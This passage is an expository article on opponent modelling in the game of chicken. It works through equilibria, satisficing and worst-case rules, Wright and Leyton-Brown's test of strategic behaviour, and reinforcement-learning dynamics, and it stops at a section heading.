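# Opponent modelling in games such as chicken, and what happens to agents that ignore each other's choices

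## Chicken, acceptability rules and opponent models

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. In the standard example, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Suppose a software agent drives each car, using the rule that an action is acceptable if it can turn out well. Going straight is acceptable under this rule because the other car may yield, so both agents go straight and crash.

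Both agents applied their test correctly, but the result depended on what the other car was about to do, which the test did not take into account. Researchers in opponent modelling, a field that spans artificial intelligence and game theory, study how an agent can estimate what another agent will choose and how it should act on that estimate. Agents need such estimates whenever each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as its own, a situation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, gives examples that include poker, robot soccer, automated negotiation and self-driving vehicles.

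### The payoff table

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives chicken these payoffs:

| | B yields | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. If one player goes straight and the other yields, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the one who yields gets -1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets -10.

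Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives their names. T, the temptation, is the payoff for going straight when the other player yields (here 1). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both yield (0). S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for yielding when the other player goes straight (-1). P, the punishment, is what each player gets in a crash (-10). Much of the literature also uses "cooperate" for yielding and "defect" for going straight.

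The order of the letters makes the game what it is. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2016), in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, set out the orderings, and for chicken the order is T > R > S > P. Two neighbouring games differ as follows:

- In the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), defecting pays more whatever the other player does.
- In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), each player does best by matching the other.

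In chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, a paper on rational reciprocity, therefore classifies chicken as "anti-coordination", the prisoner's dilemma as "dominance" and the stag hunt as "coordination".

The most important contrast here is with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford entry on that game points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so a prisoner who ignores his accomplice picks the same action as one who has studied him for years. In chicken, the better move depends on what the other player does, so A cannot tell which of its two moves has the higher payoff without some idea of what B will do.

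Clifton's formal definition of a social dilemma includes the condition 2R > T + S, which means that players do better on average by both cooperating than by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom. The payoffs in this table don't meet that condition, because 2R and T + S are both 0. The players' combined payoff is the same whether one or both of them yield, and is lower only if they crash.

### Best responses and the two pure equilibria

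For a single agent facing a passive world, the optimal decision is the one with the highest expected payoff. Leyton-Brown and Wright teach in *Game Theoretic Analysis* that an optimal strategy is ill-defined when there are several agents. Each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do, and the others are solving the same problem at the same time.

Game theory simplifies this problem by taking a forecast of the other player's behaviour as given. An agent's forecast is the probability it gives to each action the other may take next, and its best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that forecast. A's best response is to go straight if it is certain that B will yield (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), and to yield if it is certain that B will go straight (-1 instead of -10).

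A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the other's. To find the equilibria in which nobody randomises, one can go through the cells and look for a player who would rather switch, as Rasmusen (2005) does for a game between a government that may give aid and a pauper who may work. For chicken the check runs:

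- Both yield: either player gains by going straight, 1 instead of 0. This is not an equilibrium.
- A goes straight, B yields: A would drop from 1 to 0 by yielding, and B would drop from -1 to -10 by going straight. Neither moves, so this is an equilibrium.
- A yields, B goes straight: the same reasoning with the names exchanged gives another equilibrium.
- Both go straight: either player gains by yielding, -1 instead of -10. This is not an equilibrium.

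No cell passes the check in Rasmusen's game, but two pass in chicken, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. The players' positions are identical, and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. If A plays its part of one equilibrium and B plays its part of the other, both can go straight and crash. Game theorists call this miscoordination, and it can happen even to agents that reason carefully about each other.

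### The mixed equilibrium, step by step

There is one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that B goes straight. If A goes straight, it gets 1 with probability 1 - p and -10 with probability p:

(1 - p) × 1 + p × (-10) = 1 - 11p

If A yields, it gets 0 with probability 1 - p and -1 with probability p:

(1 - p) × 0 + p × (-1) = -p

A is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, since otherwise it would do better to always play the action with the higher payoff. Setting 1 - 11p = -p gives p = 0.1. The game is symmetric, so the same calculation holds for B. When each player independently goes straight with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is in a mixed equilibrium.

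Two such players both yield in 81% of encounters, exactly one yields in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each averages -0.1, which is the payoff for yielding (-p at p = 0.1). Adding up the outcomes gives the same figure, because the wins and losses cancel and leave a 1% chance of -10. So even agents that play the equilibrium exactly crash now and then. Clifton makes this point about both this equilibrium and uncoordinated choice between the pure ones. Both players would be better off always yielding, at 0 each, but either would then defect.

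The balance point matters outside equilibrium too, because it tells an agent how to use any forecast at all.

| Probability that B goes straight | A goes straight | A yields | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Go straight |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | -0.05 | Go straight |
| 0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 | Either |
| 0.2 | -1.2 | -0.2 | Yield |
| 0.5 | -4.5 | -0.5 | Yield |
| 1 | -10 | -1 | Yield |

The row for 0.2 shows why predicting B's most likely action is not enough in this game. B yields four times out of five, and the best response to a yielding B is to go straight. But an agent that goes straight would average -1.2, while one that yields would average -0.2. The agent needs to estimate the probability that B goes straight, and that estimate must be accurate when the probability is around one in ten.

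An agent can also lose more by wrongly going straight than by wrongly yielding. The gap between the two actions is 1 - 10p, so the maximum loss is 9 for wrongly going straight and 1 for wrongly yielding.

### The threshold for any game of chicken

With letters in place of numbers, going straight pays (1 - p)T + pP and yielding pays (1 - p)R + pS. Going straight is the better action when p is below

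(T - R) / ((T - R) + (S - P))

An agent gains T - R by going straight against an opponent who yields, and saves S - P by yielding to one who goes straight. Here T - R is 1 and S - P is 9, and 1 / (1 + 9) is again 0.1.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reach the same result by considering a population in which a share c of the other players cooperate. They show that the payoffs affect a player's choice only through the ratio (S - P)/(T - R). A player should cooperate when that ratio exceeds c/(1 - c), the odds that the other player cooperates. In the running example the ratio is 9, so an agent should go straight only if the odds of the other yielding are better than nine to one. A game with T = 101, R = 100, S = 9 and P = 0 has the same ratio and therefore the same best choices, though none of its payoffs is negative. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues warn that games with the same ratio can give players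 very different payoffs.

Under this formula, a worse crash leaves players in the mixed equilibrium better off, but only because both sides respond to it. If the crash payoff were -1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.001, the players would crash once in a million encounters, and their average payoff would rise from -0.1 to -0.001.

### Acceptability rules

The drivers at the start instead followed an acceptability rule, which permits an action when its possible or past results pass a fixed test, with no forecast of what others will do. "Acceptability rule" is a working label, not a standard name. It covers a family of rules that includes satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of the best. A satisficing agent counts a result as good enough when the payoff is at or above its aspiration level.

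Suppose the aspiration level is 1, and the rule permits any action that can reach it. The rule then permits only going straight, which can give a payoff of 1, because yielding can give at most 0. Two agents that follow the rule crash in every encounter and get -10 each, whereas in the mixed equilibrium they would average -0.1 each. They would still crash every time if the crash payoff were -1,000, because going straight could still give 1.

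Such a rule can do well, because going straight is the best response whenever the other agent goes straight less than a tenth of the time. On a road where 2% of drivers follow this rule and everyone else always yields, an agent that goes straight averages 0.78 per encounter, and someone who tested it there would probably be pleased with it. If the agent then sells well and one driver in ten runs the same rule, going straight scores no better than yielding. When every driver runs it, the average is -10. The rule stays the same throughout, but its results depend on the share of other drivers who go straight, which it never takes as an input.

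Not every rule in this family leads to a crash. A rule that rejects any action whose worst result is below -1 permits only yielding, so two agents that follow it pass each other safely. But such an agent also yields to drivers who would have yielded anyway, and each time it scores one point less than it would have by driving straight.

### Opponent models and forecasts

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of how another agent chooses. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may concern the other agent's next action, goals, plans or class of behaviour, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and other competitive games, but here it covers partners as well as rivals.

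For a model that predicts actions, Albrecht and Stone write the quantity to estimate as P(a_j | H), the probability that agent j takes action a_j after history H. Chicken has only two actions, so p specifies the whole forecast, and the agent chooses by comparing p with the threshold. An agent whose model returns only a class can still act on that class, for instance by keeping a ready-made strategy for each one and yielding to any opponent it labels aggressive.

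The dominant approach in chess was minimax, in which a program picks its move as if a flawless opponent will make the reply that hurts it most. The program therefore doesn't need to forecast what its actual opponent will do. But real players have limits and biases, and researchers found that a program with knowledge of those weaknesses could get better results than minimax. In chicken, an agent that guards against the worst case always yields, which is safe but lets anyone who notices exploit it.

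Albrecht and Stone acknowledge work on agents that learn to coordinate without modelling each other. They see modelling as a key requirement mainly where agents have no protocol for coordinating or communicating. For example, two cars that can agree by radio on who goes first have much less need to predict what the other will do.

### The order of the work

Someone who builds or assesses an agent for encounters like these has several jobs to do, and the later ones lean on the earlier ones:

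1. Check the agent's decision rule, starting with what it permits in a single encounter. If the rule adjusts to its own results over repeated rounds, as some satisficing rules do, check also where the adjustment leads.
2. Give the agent a forecast of the other agent's action, and find out how far to trust it.
3. Settle which equilibrium the agents will play, since two good forecasters can still crash over who should yield. A shared signal can do this, in what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium.
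4. Decide how the agent should act when the other agent is forecasting it in turn, and may change its behaviour because of what it expects.
5. Test whether the agent really models its opponent, which means checking that its choices change when the opponent does.

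## Checking a rule in a single encounter

One can test whether a decision rule takes account of the other agent by changing only the other agent's payoffs and seeing whether the rule's choice ever changes. If it never does, the rule ignores the other agent's incentives, even if its designer says otherwise.

*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) uses this idea to define other responsiveness. In the paper, a rule is a function that takes a game's full payoff table and returns a probability for each of the agent's actions. The rule is other responsive if there is at least one pair of games in which the agent's own payoffs are the same but the rule returns different probabilities. Finding one such pair is enough to show that a rule is other responsive. Testing pairs can't show that a rule is not, because an untested pair might still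 produce different probabilities, so the assessor has to examine how the rule calculates its probabilities and confirm that it never uses the other agent's payoffs.

A rule's description doesn't reliably show whether the rule models other players. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that a rule written with no mention of beliefs about others may be equivalent to one that uses them. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in GameNet, a neural network that predicts how people play simple games. GameNet's designers meant one part of it to represent people who don't reason about others. d'Eon and colleagues found that, with certain weights, that part identifies the action that offers the other player the highest possible payoff and responds as if the other player will take it.

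### Changing the other driver's payoffs

Suppose B's payoff for a crash rises from -10 to 0, perhaps because B is now driving a tank. A's payoffs stay the same.

| | B yields | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, -1 | -10, 0 |

Going straight is now strictly dominant for B, meaning it is better for B whatever A does (1 instead of 0 if A yields, and 0 instead of -1 if A goes straight). An agent in A's position that models B expects B to go straight, so it yields and gets -1. An agent whose rule ignores B's payoffs must do whatever it did in the original game. If it went straight then, it goes straight again and gets -10.

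But if it yielded in the original game, it also yields here and gets the same -1 as the agent with a forecast. To tell the two apart, the assessor needs to change the game in the opposite direction, by restoring B's crash payoff to -10 and lowering B's payoff for going straight against a yielding A from 1 to -1. Yielding is now dominant for B. An agent that models B goes straight and gets 1, while an agent following the cautious rule still yields and gets 0.

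A's payoffs are the same in both altered games, so a rule that doesn't use B's payoffs must behave the same way in both, and that behaviour is wrong in at least one of them.

Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, makes a similar change to a game in which two players each choose H or L. Both get 6 if they both choose H, both get 3 if they both choose L, and otherwise they get nothing. One argument for H is that its best result is better than L's and its worst result is no worse. Colman raises the second player's payoff for choosing L against H from 0 to 7, which makes L dominant for the second player. A first player who expects this will also choose L and get 3. The argument for H uses only the first player's payoffs, which haven't changed, so a first player who follows it still chooses H and now gets nothing, which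 Colman calls "manifestly absurd".

### Caring about the other agent's payoffs without forecasting

An agent can respond to B's payoffs without predicting what B will do. One rule that Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss is to pick the action that could lead to the highest combined payoff, choosing at random if several could. In the running example, the combined payoff is 0 in every outcome except a crash, so an agent following this rule yields or goes straight with equal probability. If B's payoff when both yield rises from 0 to 5, the highest combined payoff becomes 5. Only yielding can lead to it, so the agent always yields.

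The rule is therefore other-responsive. But the change also makes yielding dominant for B (5 instead of 1, or -1 instead of -10), so a self-interested agent that predicted B's action would go straight. The combined-payoff rule does the opposite because it uses B's payoffs as part of the total to increase, not as evidence of what B will do.

Something similar may be true of people. When d'Eon and colleagues limited the non-reasoning part of their model to each player's own payoffs, the model predicted human play less well.

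Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore add a second condition, dominance responsiveness, which requires some concern for one's own payoffs. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative beats it whatever the others do. If an action is strictly dominant for the agent in one game and strictly dominated in another game with the same action names, a dominance-responsive rule must return different probabilities in the two games. This is a very weak requirement, because any change in the probabilities satisfies it, even if the agent doesn't play the dominant action.

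A rule that meets both conditions is strategic in Wright and Leyton-Brown's sense. They prove that rules which play a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium are strategic. Two small games show that the combined-payoff rule is not. In the first game, whatever B does, "up" gives A 3 and B 0, and "down" gives A 0 and B 3. In the second game, the two actions swap payoffs. "Up" is A's dominant action in the first game and a dominated action in the second, but the payoffs add up to 3 in every outcome of both. The rule therefore treats the games the same and plays each action with equal probability.

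### Elementary rules and the main theorem

The combined-payoff rule is what Wright and Leyton-Brown call elementary. An elementary rule gives each outcome a single score based only on the players' payoffs in that outcome, then chooses using only the table of scores. The method for choosing from the table can be arbitrarily complicated. Any rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs is elementary, since the payoff itself can be the score. A rule based on the smallest gap between the players' payoffs is elementary too.

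The definition needs a safeguard because one real number can encode two. A designer could interleave the digits of A's payoff with the digits of B's, and a later step could recover both. Wright and Leyton-Brown rule this out with a "no smuggling" condition, which requires the score either to depend on only one player's payoff or to lose some information about every player's payoff. A score loses information about a player's payoff if two outcomes can give that player different payoffs and still have the same score.

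Their main theorem is that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. The proof has three parts:

1. Suppose an elementary rule scores each outcome by the agent's own payoff. Changing the other agent's payoffs leaves every score as it was, so the choice can't change. The rule is not other responsive, and so it is not strategic.
2. Suppose instead that the score loses some information about the agent's own payoff. Then there are two pairs of payoffs with the same score, one of which is better for the agent. Use them to build two games like the "up" and "down" games above. The agent's dominant action in one game is dominated in the other, but all the scores are equal, so the rule behaves identically in both. It is not dominance responsive, and so it is not strategic.
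3. For the converse, suppose a rule is dominance responsive but not strategic. Then it can't be other responsive, which means that its choices depend only on the agent's own payoffs. Those payoffs can serve as the scores, so the rule is elementary.

d'Eon and colleagues explain the result intuitively. To forecast B from the payoff table an agent needs B's payoffs, and to respond to the forecast it needs its own. If it has squeezed the two into one number for each outcome, it no longer has what it needs to do both.

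This theorem lets someone checking an agent establish that a rule is nonstrategic without trying endless pairs of games. They only need to show that the rule can work from one honest score per outcome. However, three of the theorem's limits matter in practice.

The payoff test covers rules whose only input is a payoff table, but agents can also forecast from other evidence. An agent that counts how often B has gone straight in the past, and best-responds to that frequency, may never look at B's payoffs. It would fail the test even though it forecasts B's choice, possibly well. An assessor who finds that a rule ignores B's payoffs should also check whether it responds to B's past choices.

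A strategic rule can still be a terrible one. For example, an agent might never play a strictly dominated action and otherwise, in games of this size, go straight if B's crash payoff is above -5 and yield if it is not. This agent is strategic because it responds to both B's payoffs and dominance. But when B gets the tank and B's crash payoff rises to 0, the agent switches from yielding to going straight, just when B is certain to go straight as well.

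Agents often blend several rules, and a blend of elementary rules need not be elementary. Wright and Leyton-Brown proved in 2020 that such blends are still nonstrategic, but their result requires more players than there are scores in the blend, so it doesn't cover a blend of two different scores in a game between two drivers. They later revised the definitions. In the revised result, which d'Eon and colleagues restate for two-player games, no weighted average of elementary rules can be a noisy best response to a model of the other player, provided that the model makes an overwhelmingly dominant action the other player's most likely choice.

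### Four rules in the running example

An agent following any of the four rules below chooses without looking at B's payoffs. The table shows the agent's payoff under each rule. A crash is worth -10 except in the third column.

| Rule | Against itself | Against itself, crash worth -1.5 | B certain to go straight | B certain to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | -10 | -1.5 | -10 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 0 | -1.5 | -1 | 0 |
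| Worst case | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Universalising | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |

An agent that forecast B correctly would get -1 in the fourth column and 1 in the last. None of the rules manages both.

The possibility rule permits an action if some reply by the other driver would give the agent a payoff of at least 0.5. Only going straight can yield that much, as with the earlier aspiration level of 1, so two agents that use the rule crash.

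Changing the pass mark doesn't fix the rule, because the rule treats a 1% chance of a good result the same as a 99% chance. At a pass mark of 0 it permits both actions, and the agent has to choose between them in some other way. If both agents toss a coin, they crash in a quarter of encounters and average -2.5. At any pass mark above 1 the rule permits neither action.

The equal-weights rule averages each action's possible payoffs and picks the action with the higher average. Going straight averages (1 - 10) / 2 = -4.5 and yielding averages (0 - 1) / 2 = -0.5, so the agent yields. Two such agents pass each other safely, and a designer who tested only this game might conclude that the rule is cautious.

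If a crash is worth -1.5, the game is still chicken, since a crash remains the worst result. But going straight averages (1 - 1.5) / 2 = -0.25, which beats the average of -0.5 for yielding. Both agents therefore go straight and get -1.5 each, when they could have had 0 each by yielding. In the running example, the rule makes agents crash in every game of chicken where a crash is mild enough to be worth more than -2.

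The rule can be defended as containing a forecast, that B is equally likely to do either thing, but no evidence about B can ever change that forecast. Colman points out that expected payoffs are undefined in a game until one assumes something about the other players, and equal weights are the simplest assumption available. Level-k reasoning, a theory of how people forecast each other in steps, usually starts from a player who chooses at random. An equal-weights agent is one step up, because it gives its best response to such a player.

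Colman also shows that assuming equal chances can lead to a contradiction. In his H and L game, this assumption favours H, with an average payoff of 3 against 1.5 for L. But if each player can work out that the other will reason this way, each should be certain that the other will choose H, so the chances were not equal. The mistake does no harm here, because both players choose H and each gets 6. In chicken with mild crashes, the same mistake leads both agents to expect a 50% chance that the other will yield, when the true chance is zero.

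The rule's choice also depends on how the designer lists B's actions. If a crash is worth -2.5 and B has two actions, going straight averages -0.75 and yielding averages -0.5, so the agent yields. If the designer splits B's yielding into "brake" and "swerve", with the same payoffs for each, the weight on B going straight falls from a half to a third. The averages become about -0.17 for going straight and -0.33 for yielding, so the agent goes straight, even though the road and the other driver are the same.

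Wright and Leyton-Brown's examples of nonstrategic rules include minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best response is smallest. In any two-by-two game of chicken, it makes the same choices as averaging with equal weights. Under both rules, an agent goes straight when it can lose less by wrongly going straight than the 1 it can lose by wrongly yielding.

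The worst-case rule picks the action whose worst result is best. In chicken, that action is always yielding. Yielding is safe however mild or severe the crash would be, but it gives up the gains from going straight against drivers who would have yielded.

The rule makes most sense in zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses, so the opponent wants the agent to do as badly as possible. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that a player can compute an equilibrium of such a game from its own payoffs alone, but that an agent that always did this would play every game as if it were zero-sum. In chicken, the worst outcome for A is a crash, which B also wants to avoid because it is the worst outcome for B too.

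The mistake loses the players more in a stag hunt, where they do best by cooperating. Suppose two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both chase hares. If they choose differently, the one chasing hares gets 2 and the one hunting the stag gets 0. Two worst-case agents both chase hares, because the worst result is then 1 rather than 0, and they get 1 each. Both hunting the stag and both chasing hares are equilibria, but these agents end up in the poorer one because each guards against a partner who has no reason to let it down.

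An agent that follows the universalising rule considers what would happen if everyone did the same. If everyone yields, each driver gets 0, and if everyone goes straight, each gets -10, so the rule permits yielding but not going straight. Two agents that follow the rule get 0 each, which is slightly better than the -0.1 they would average in the mixed equilibrium. An opponent that doesn't follow it can go straight every time, leaving the universalising agent with -1.

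This rule has a more basic problem when the agents need to do different things. Suppose two people arrive together at a door that only one can pass through at a time. Whoever goes first gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait they get 0 each, and if both go they collide and get -1 each. The rule compares everyone going with everyone waiting and picks waiting, so both people stand at the door, although both would be better off if either one went and the other waited.

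Letting the rule use coin tosses helps only a little. If everyone goes first with probability q, each person's average payoff is 3q(1 - q) - q², which peaks at about 0.56 when q = 3/8. At that point, 39% of encounters end in a standstill and 14% in a collision. Taking turns would average 1.5. Everyone could also solve the problem by following the instruction "the person on the left goes first", but both people must recognise the same sign of whose turn it is.

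The rule avoids this difficulty in the running example only because the drivers' combined payoff there is 0 whether one yields or both do, so they lose nothing overall when neither goes first.

### When a rule without a forecast is good enough

An agent with a dominant action doesn't need a forecast, because that action is its best response whatever the other agent does. But a rule can still fail to single out that action. In Colman's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and cooperating can yield 3 while defecting can yield 4. A possibility rule with a pass mark of 2.5 therefore permits both, even though defecting is dominant. The universalising rule picks cooperation, which is dominated and so isn't a best response, though its designer may want that result because two cooperators do better than two defectors.

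An agent that learns its payoffs by trial can miss a dominant action too. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) studies players who know only which actions they have. Each player tries every action once, against an opponent whose action varies between trials, and then adopts the action that gave the best result. But in equilibrium, where newcomers choose each action as often as the existing population does, players with two actions never use a strictly dominated one.

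With three actions, people may choose dominated ones. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books and decide how many to give away. Each values their own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3. Keeping both books is dominant, because giving one away brings nothing in return. Yet in one equilibrium people give away one book 28% of the time and two books 20% of the time. Someone who kept both books when their partner did the same (payoff 2), and gave both away when their partner did too (payoff 6), would conclude that giving is better.

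Ignoring the other agent may also be acceptable if mistakes do little harm. One way to measure the harm is the most an agent can lose compared with its best response, but this can understate the damage when many agents share a rule. If a crash scores -1.5, an agent that wrongly goes straight loses only 0.5, because yielding would have scored -1. But if two equal-weights agents both make this mistake, each scores 1.5 less than if both had yielded. A designer who plans to sell the same agent to many drivers should consider this larger loss.

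That leaves games like the running example, where no action is dominant and a crash is a large loss. A cautious rule can still be a reasonable choice if the designer knows roughly how much it gives up. On the earlier road where 2% of drivers go straight, always yielding scores 0.8 less per encounter than always going straight, a large sacrifice when the most an agent can win is 1. Once more than a tenth of drivers go straight, yielding is better, and an agent that knew the exact share but couldn't tell drivers apart would do no better than always yielding. The designer still has to estimate the share, but can do so once, before releasing the agent, and only needs to know whether it is above or below a tenth. An agent that could recognise individual drivers who are about to yield would gain 1 from each of them.

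## Checking a rule that adjusts to its own results

Agents that meet repeatedly can change what they do after a bad result. Under a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last action if the payoff was at least the aspiration level and otherwise switches to the other action. The agent needs to remember only its last action and payoff. It doesn't forecast the other agent's choice, but that choice still affects its behaviour because its payoff depends on what both agents do. To check such a rule, one has to follow it over many rounds.

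Suppose both drivers have an aspiration level of 0.5 and start by going straight. They crash, get -10 each, and both switch. In the second round both yield and get 0 each, which is still below 0.5, so both switch back and crash again. They crash every second round and average -5 per round. Other starting actions lead to the same cycle. If A goes straight and B yields, A gets 1 and stays, while B gets -1 and switches, so they crash in the next round.

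These agents always switch at the same moment. If each dissatisfied agent instead tosses a coin to choose between its two actions, the regular cycle disappears, but the agents still crash in 37.5% of rounds and average -3.75. Making them more reluctant to switch never brings the crash rate below a third, because no outcome satisfies both of them.

### Where the agents come to rest

The agents stop changing when they reach an outcome that gives each of them at least its aspiration level. In the running example, if both have the same aspiration level, these resting points are:

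- Above 0 and up to 1: none. Only a payoff of 1 is good enough, and the drivers can't both get it in the same round.
- Above -1 and up to 0: both yield.
- Above -10 and up to -1: every outcome except the crash.

At -10 or below, even the crash is a resting point.

With an aspiration level of exactly 0, two win-stay, lose-shift agents settle into yielding after at most one crash, whatever they do first. But this depends on the designer knowing the payoffs. If braking wastes a little fuel, so that both drivers get -0.1 when they yield, an aspiration level of 0 is too high and the agents go back to crashing every second round.

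The next table gives the long-run average payoff of an agent that starts by going straight. In the second column, its opponent is a copy of itself.

| Aspiration level | Against itself | Against a driver who always goes straight | Against a driver who always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -5 | -5.5 | 1 |
| -0.5 | 0 | -5.5 | 1 |
| -5 | 0 | -1 | 1 |

A designer who tested the agent only against copies of itself would see no difference between aspiration levels of -0.5 and -5. But against a driver who never yields, the agent with a level of -0.5 gets -1 for yielding, which is below that level, so it tries going straight, crashes, and goes back to yielding, over and over.

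Apart from one crash at the start, the agent with an aspiration level of -5 does as well in the last two columns as an agent that correctly predicts the other driver's choices. But it is easily satisfied. If it starts by yielding to a driver who always yields, it gets 0 and never finds out that going straight would give it 1. If two copies start with different actions, they keep them, so one gets 1 and the other -1 in every round.

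Occasional mistakes also lower the agents' payoffs. Suppose two agents with an aspiration level of -0.5 have settled into yielding, and A goes straight by accident. A gets 1 and goes straight again, while B gets -1 and switches to going straight, so they crash before returning to yielding. Almost every mistake causes a crash in this way. If each agent makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, both average about -0.2, worse than the -0.1 they would average in the mixed equilibrium.

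### Learning in small steps

Macy and Flache (2002) studied agents that adjust more gradually. The agents follow a version of the Bush-Mosteller model, a 1955 theory of learning in which an agent holds a probability for each action and raises or lowers it after seeing the result. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated Macy and Flache's model and worked out what behaviour it leads to.

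After each round, an agent calculates a stimulus s for the action it has just taken:

s = (payoff - aspiration level) / (largest gap between the aspiration level and any of the four payoffs)

The stimulus always lies between -1 and 1. If p is the probability of the action just taken and l is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, the agent then updates p:

- If s is 0 or more, the new p is p + (1 - p) × l × s.
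- If s is negative, the new p is p + p × l × s.

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* uses a variant of the same update without a separate learning rate.

In the running example, a driver learns much more from a crash than from a round in which both drivers yield. With an aspiration level of -0.5, the largest gap between that level and any payoff is 9.5, for a crash. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and a driver is equally likely to yield or go straight. A crash gives a stimulus of -1 and cuts the driver's probability of going straight from 0.5 to 0.25. If both yield, the stimulus is 0.5 / 9.5, or about 0.05, and the probability of yielding rises only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

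Macy and Flache applied the model to chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, which differ in why a player might defect. Izquierdo and colleagues describe these reasons as greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear, when being exploited yields less than mutual defection (S < P). Chicken has only greed, the stag hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

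The long-run result depends on how the aspiration level compares with the maximin, the largest payoff an agent can guarantee itself. In chicken the maximin is the payoff for yielding to a driver who goes straight, here -1. Izquierdo and colleagues report that if both agents' aspiration levels are above their maximin and mutual cooperation satisfies both, they converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1. In the running example, that covers aspiration levels between -1 and 0. If mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy both, the agents never settle. If the aspiration level is between -10 and -1, all three outcomes without a crash are possible end points, and which one the agents reach depends on the starting probabilities and luck.

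The agents converge with probability 1, but this can take an extremely long time. They can spend most of that time near a balance point, where the expected changes in their probabilities cancel out. Izquierdo and colleagues call such a point a self-correcting equilibrium if the agents tend to return to it after small disturbances.

To find the balance point for the running example, with an aspiration level of -0.5, we list how each outcome changes A's probability of yielding. Each driver goes straight with probability q. The actual changes are the values in the last column multiplied by l / 9.5.

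| Outcome | Chance | Change in A's probability of yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | (1 - q)² | +0.5q |
| A goes straight, B yields | q(1 - q) | -1.5(1 - q) |
| A yields, B goes straight | q(1 - q) | -0.5(1 - q) |
| Crash | q² | +9.5q |

Multiplying each change by its chance and adding the results gives q × (9.5q² - 1.5(1 - q)²). This is zero when q is about 0.28. At that point the drivers crash in about 8% of rounds and average -0.81, roughly eight times the loss in the mixed equilibrium. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the same calculation gives q of about 0.35, crashes in 12% of rounds, and an average of -1.2. That is poor, but far better than the -5 that win-stay, lose-shift agents get with the same aspiration level.

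With an aspiration level of -5, slow learners usually end up with one driver always going straight and the other always yielding. Mutual yielding is also satisfactory, at 5 above the aspiration level, but a driver who occasionally goes straight against a yielder gets 6 above it and so learns to go straight more often.

How long agents stay near a balance point depends mainly on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2. At the balance point of this game, each player cooperates 37% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.5, both players were almost certain to be cooperating after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, they were still clustered around the balance point after more than two million rounds, although theory guarantees that they eventually cooperate.

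To leave the balance point for good, the agents need an unbroken run of mutual cooperation. In that prisoner's dilemma, if both players cooperate with probability 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues put the chance that they start such a run immediately and never defect again at about 44%. The same calculation for the running example, with an aspiration level of -0.5, gives about 0.04%. Each safe pass reinforces yielding so weakly that one of the drivers will almost certainly go straight before the habit forms. A worse crash weakens the reinforcement further, because it increases the largest gap and shrinks every other stimulus.

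Mistakes can also change which resting point the agents favour. Izquierdo and colleagues lowered the aspiration level in their prisoner's dilemma to 0.5, so that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection were satisfactory. When the players started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, about 70% of runs ended in cooperation and 30% in defection. In simulations where the players made occasional mistakes, only mutual defection appeared to last. One accidental defection is enough to disturb mutual cooperation, but both players must cooperate by accident at the same time to disturb mutual defection.

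*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) finds that larger groups can get stuck too. When players respond strongly to their payoffs, a population can settle at one of several levels of cooperation or enter a state it can't leave. If players make some irrational choices, the population can leave that state, but this takes so long that the state still matters in experiments.

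### Letting the aspiration level fall

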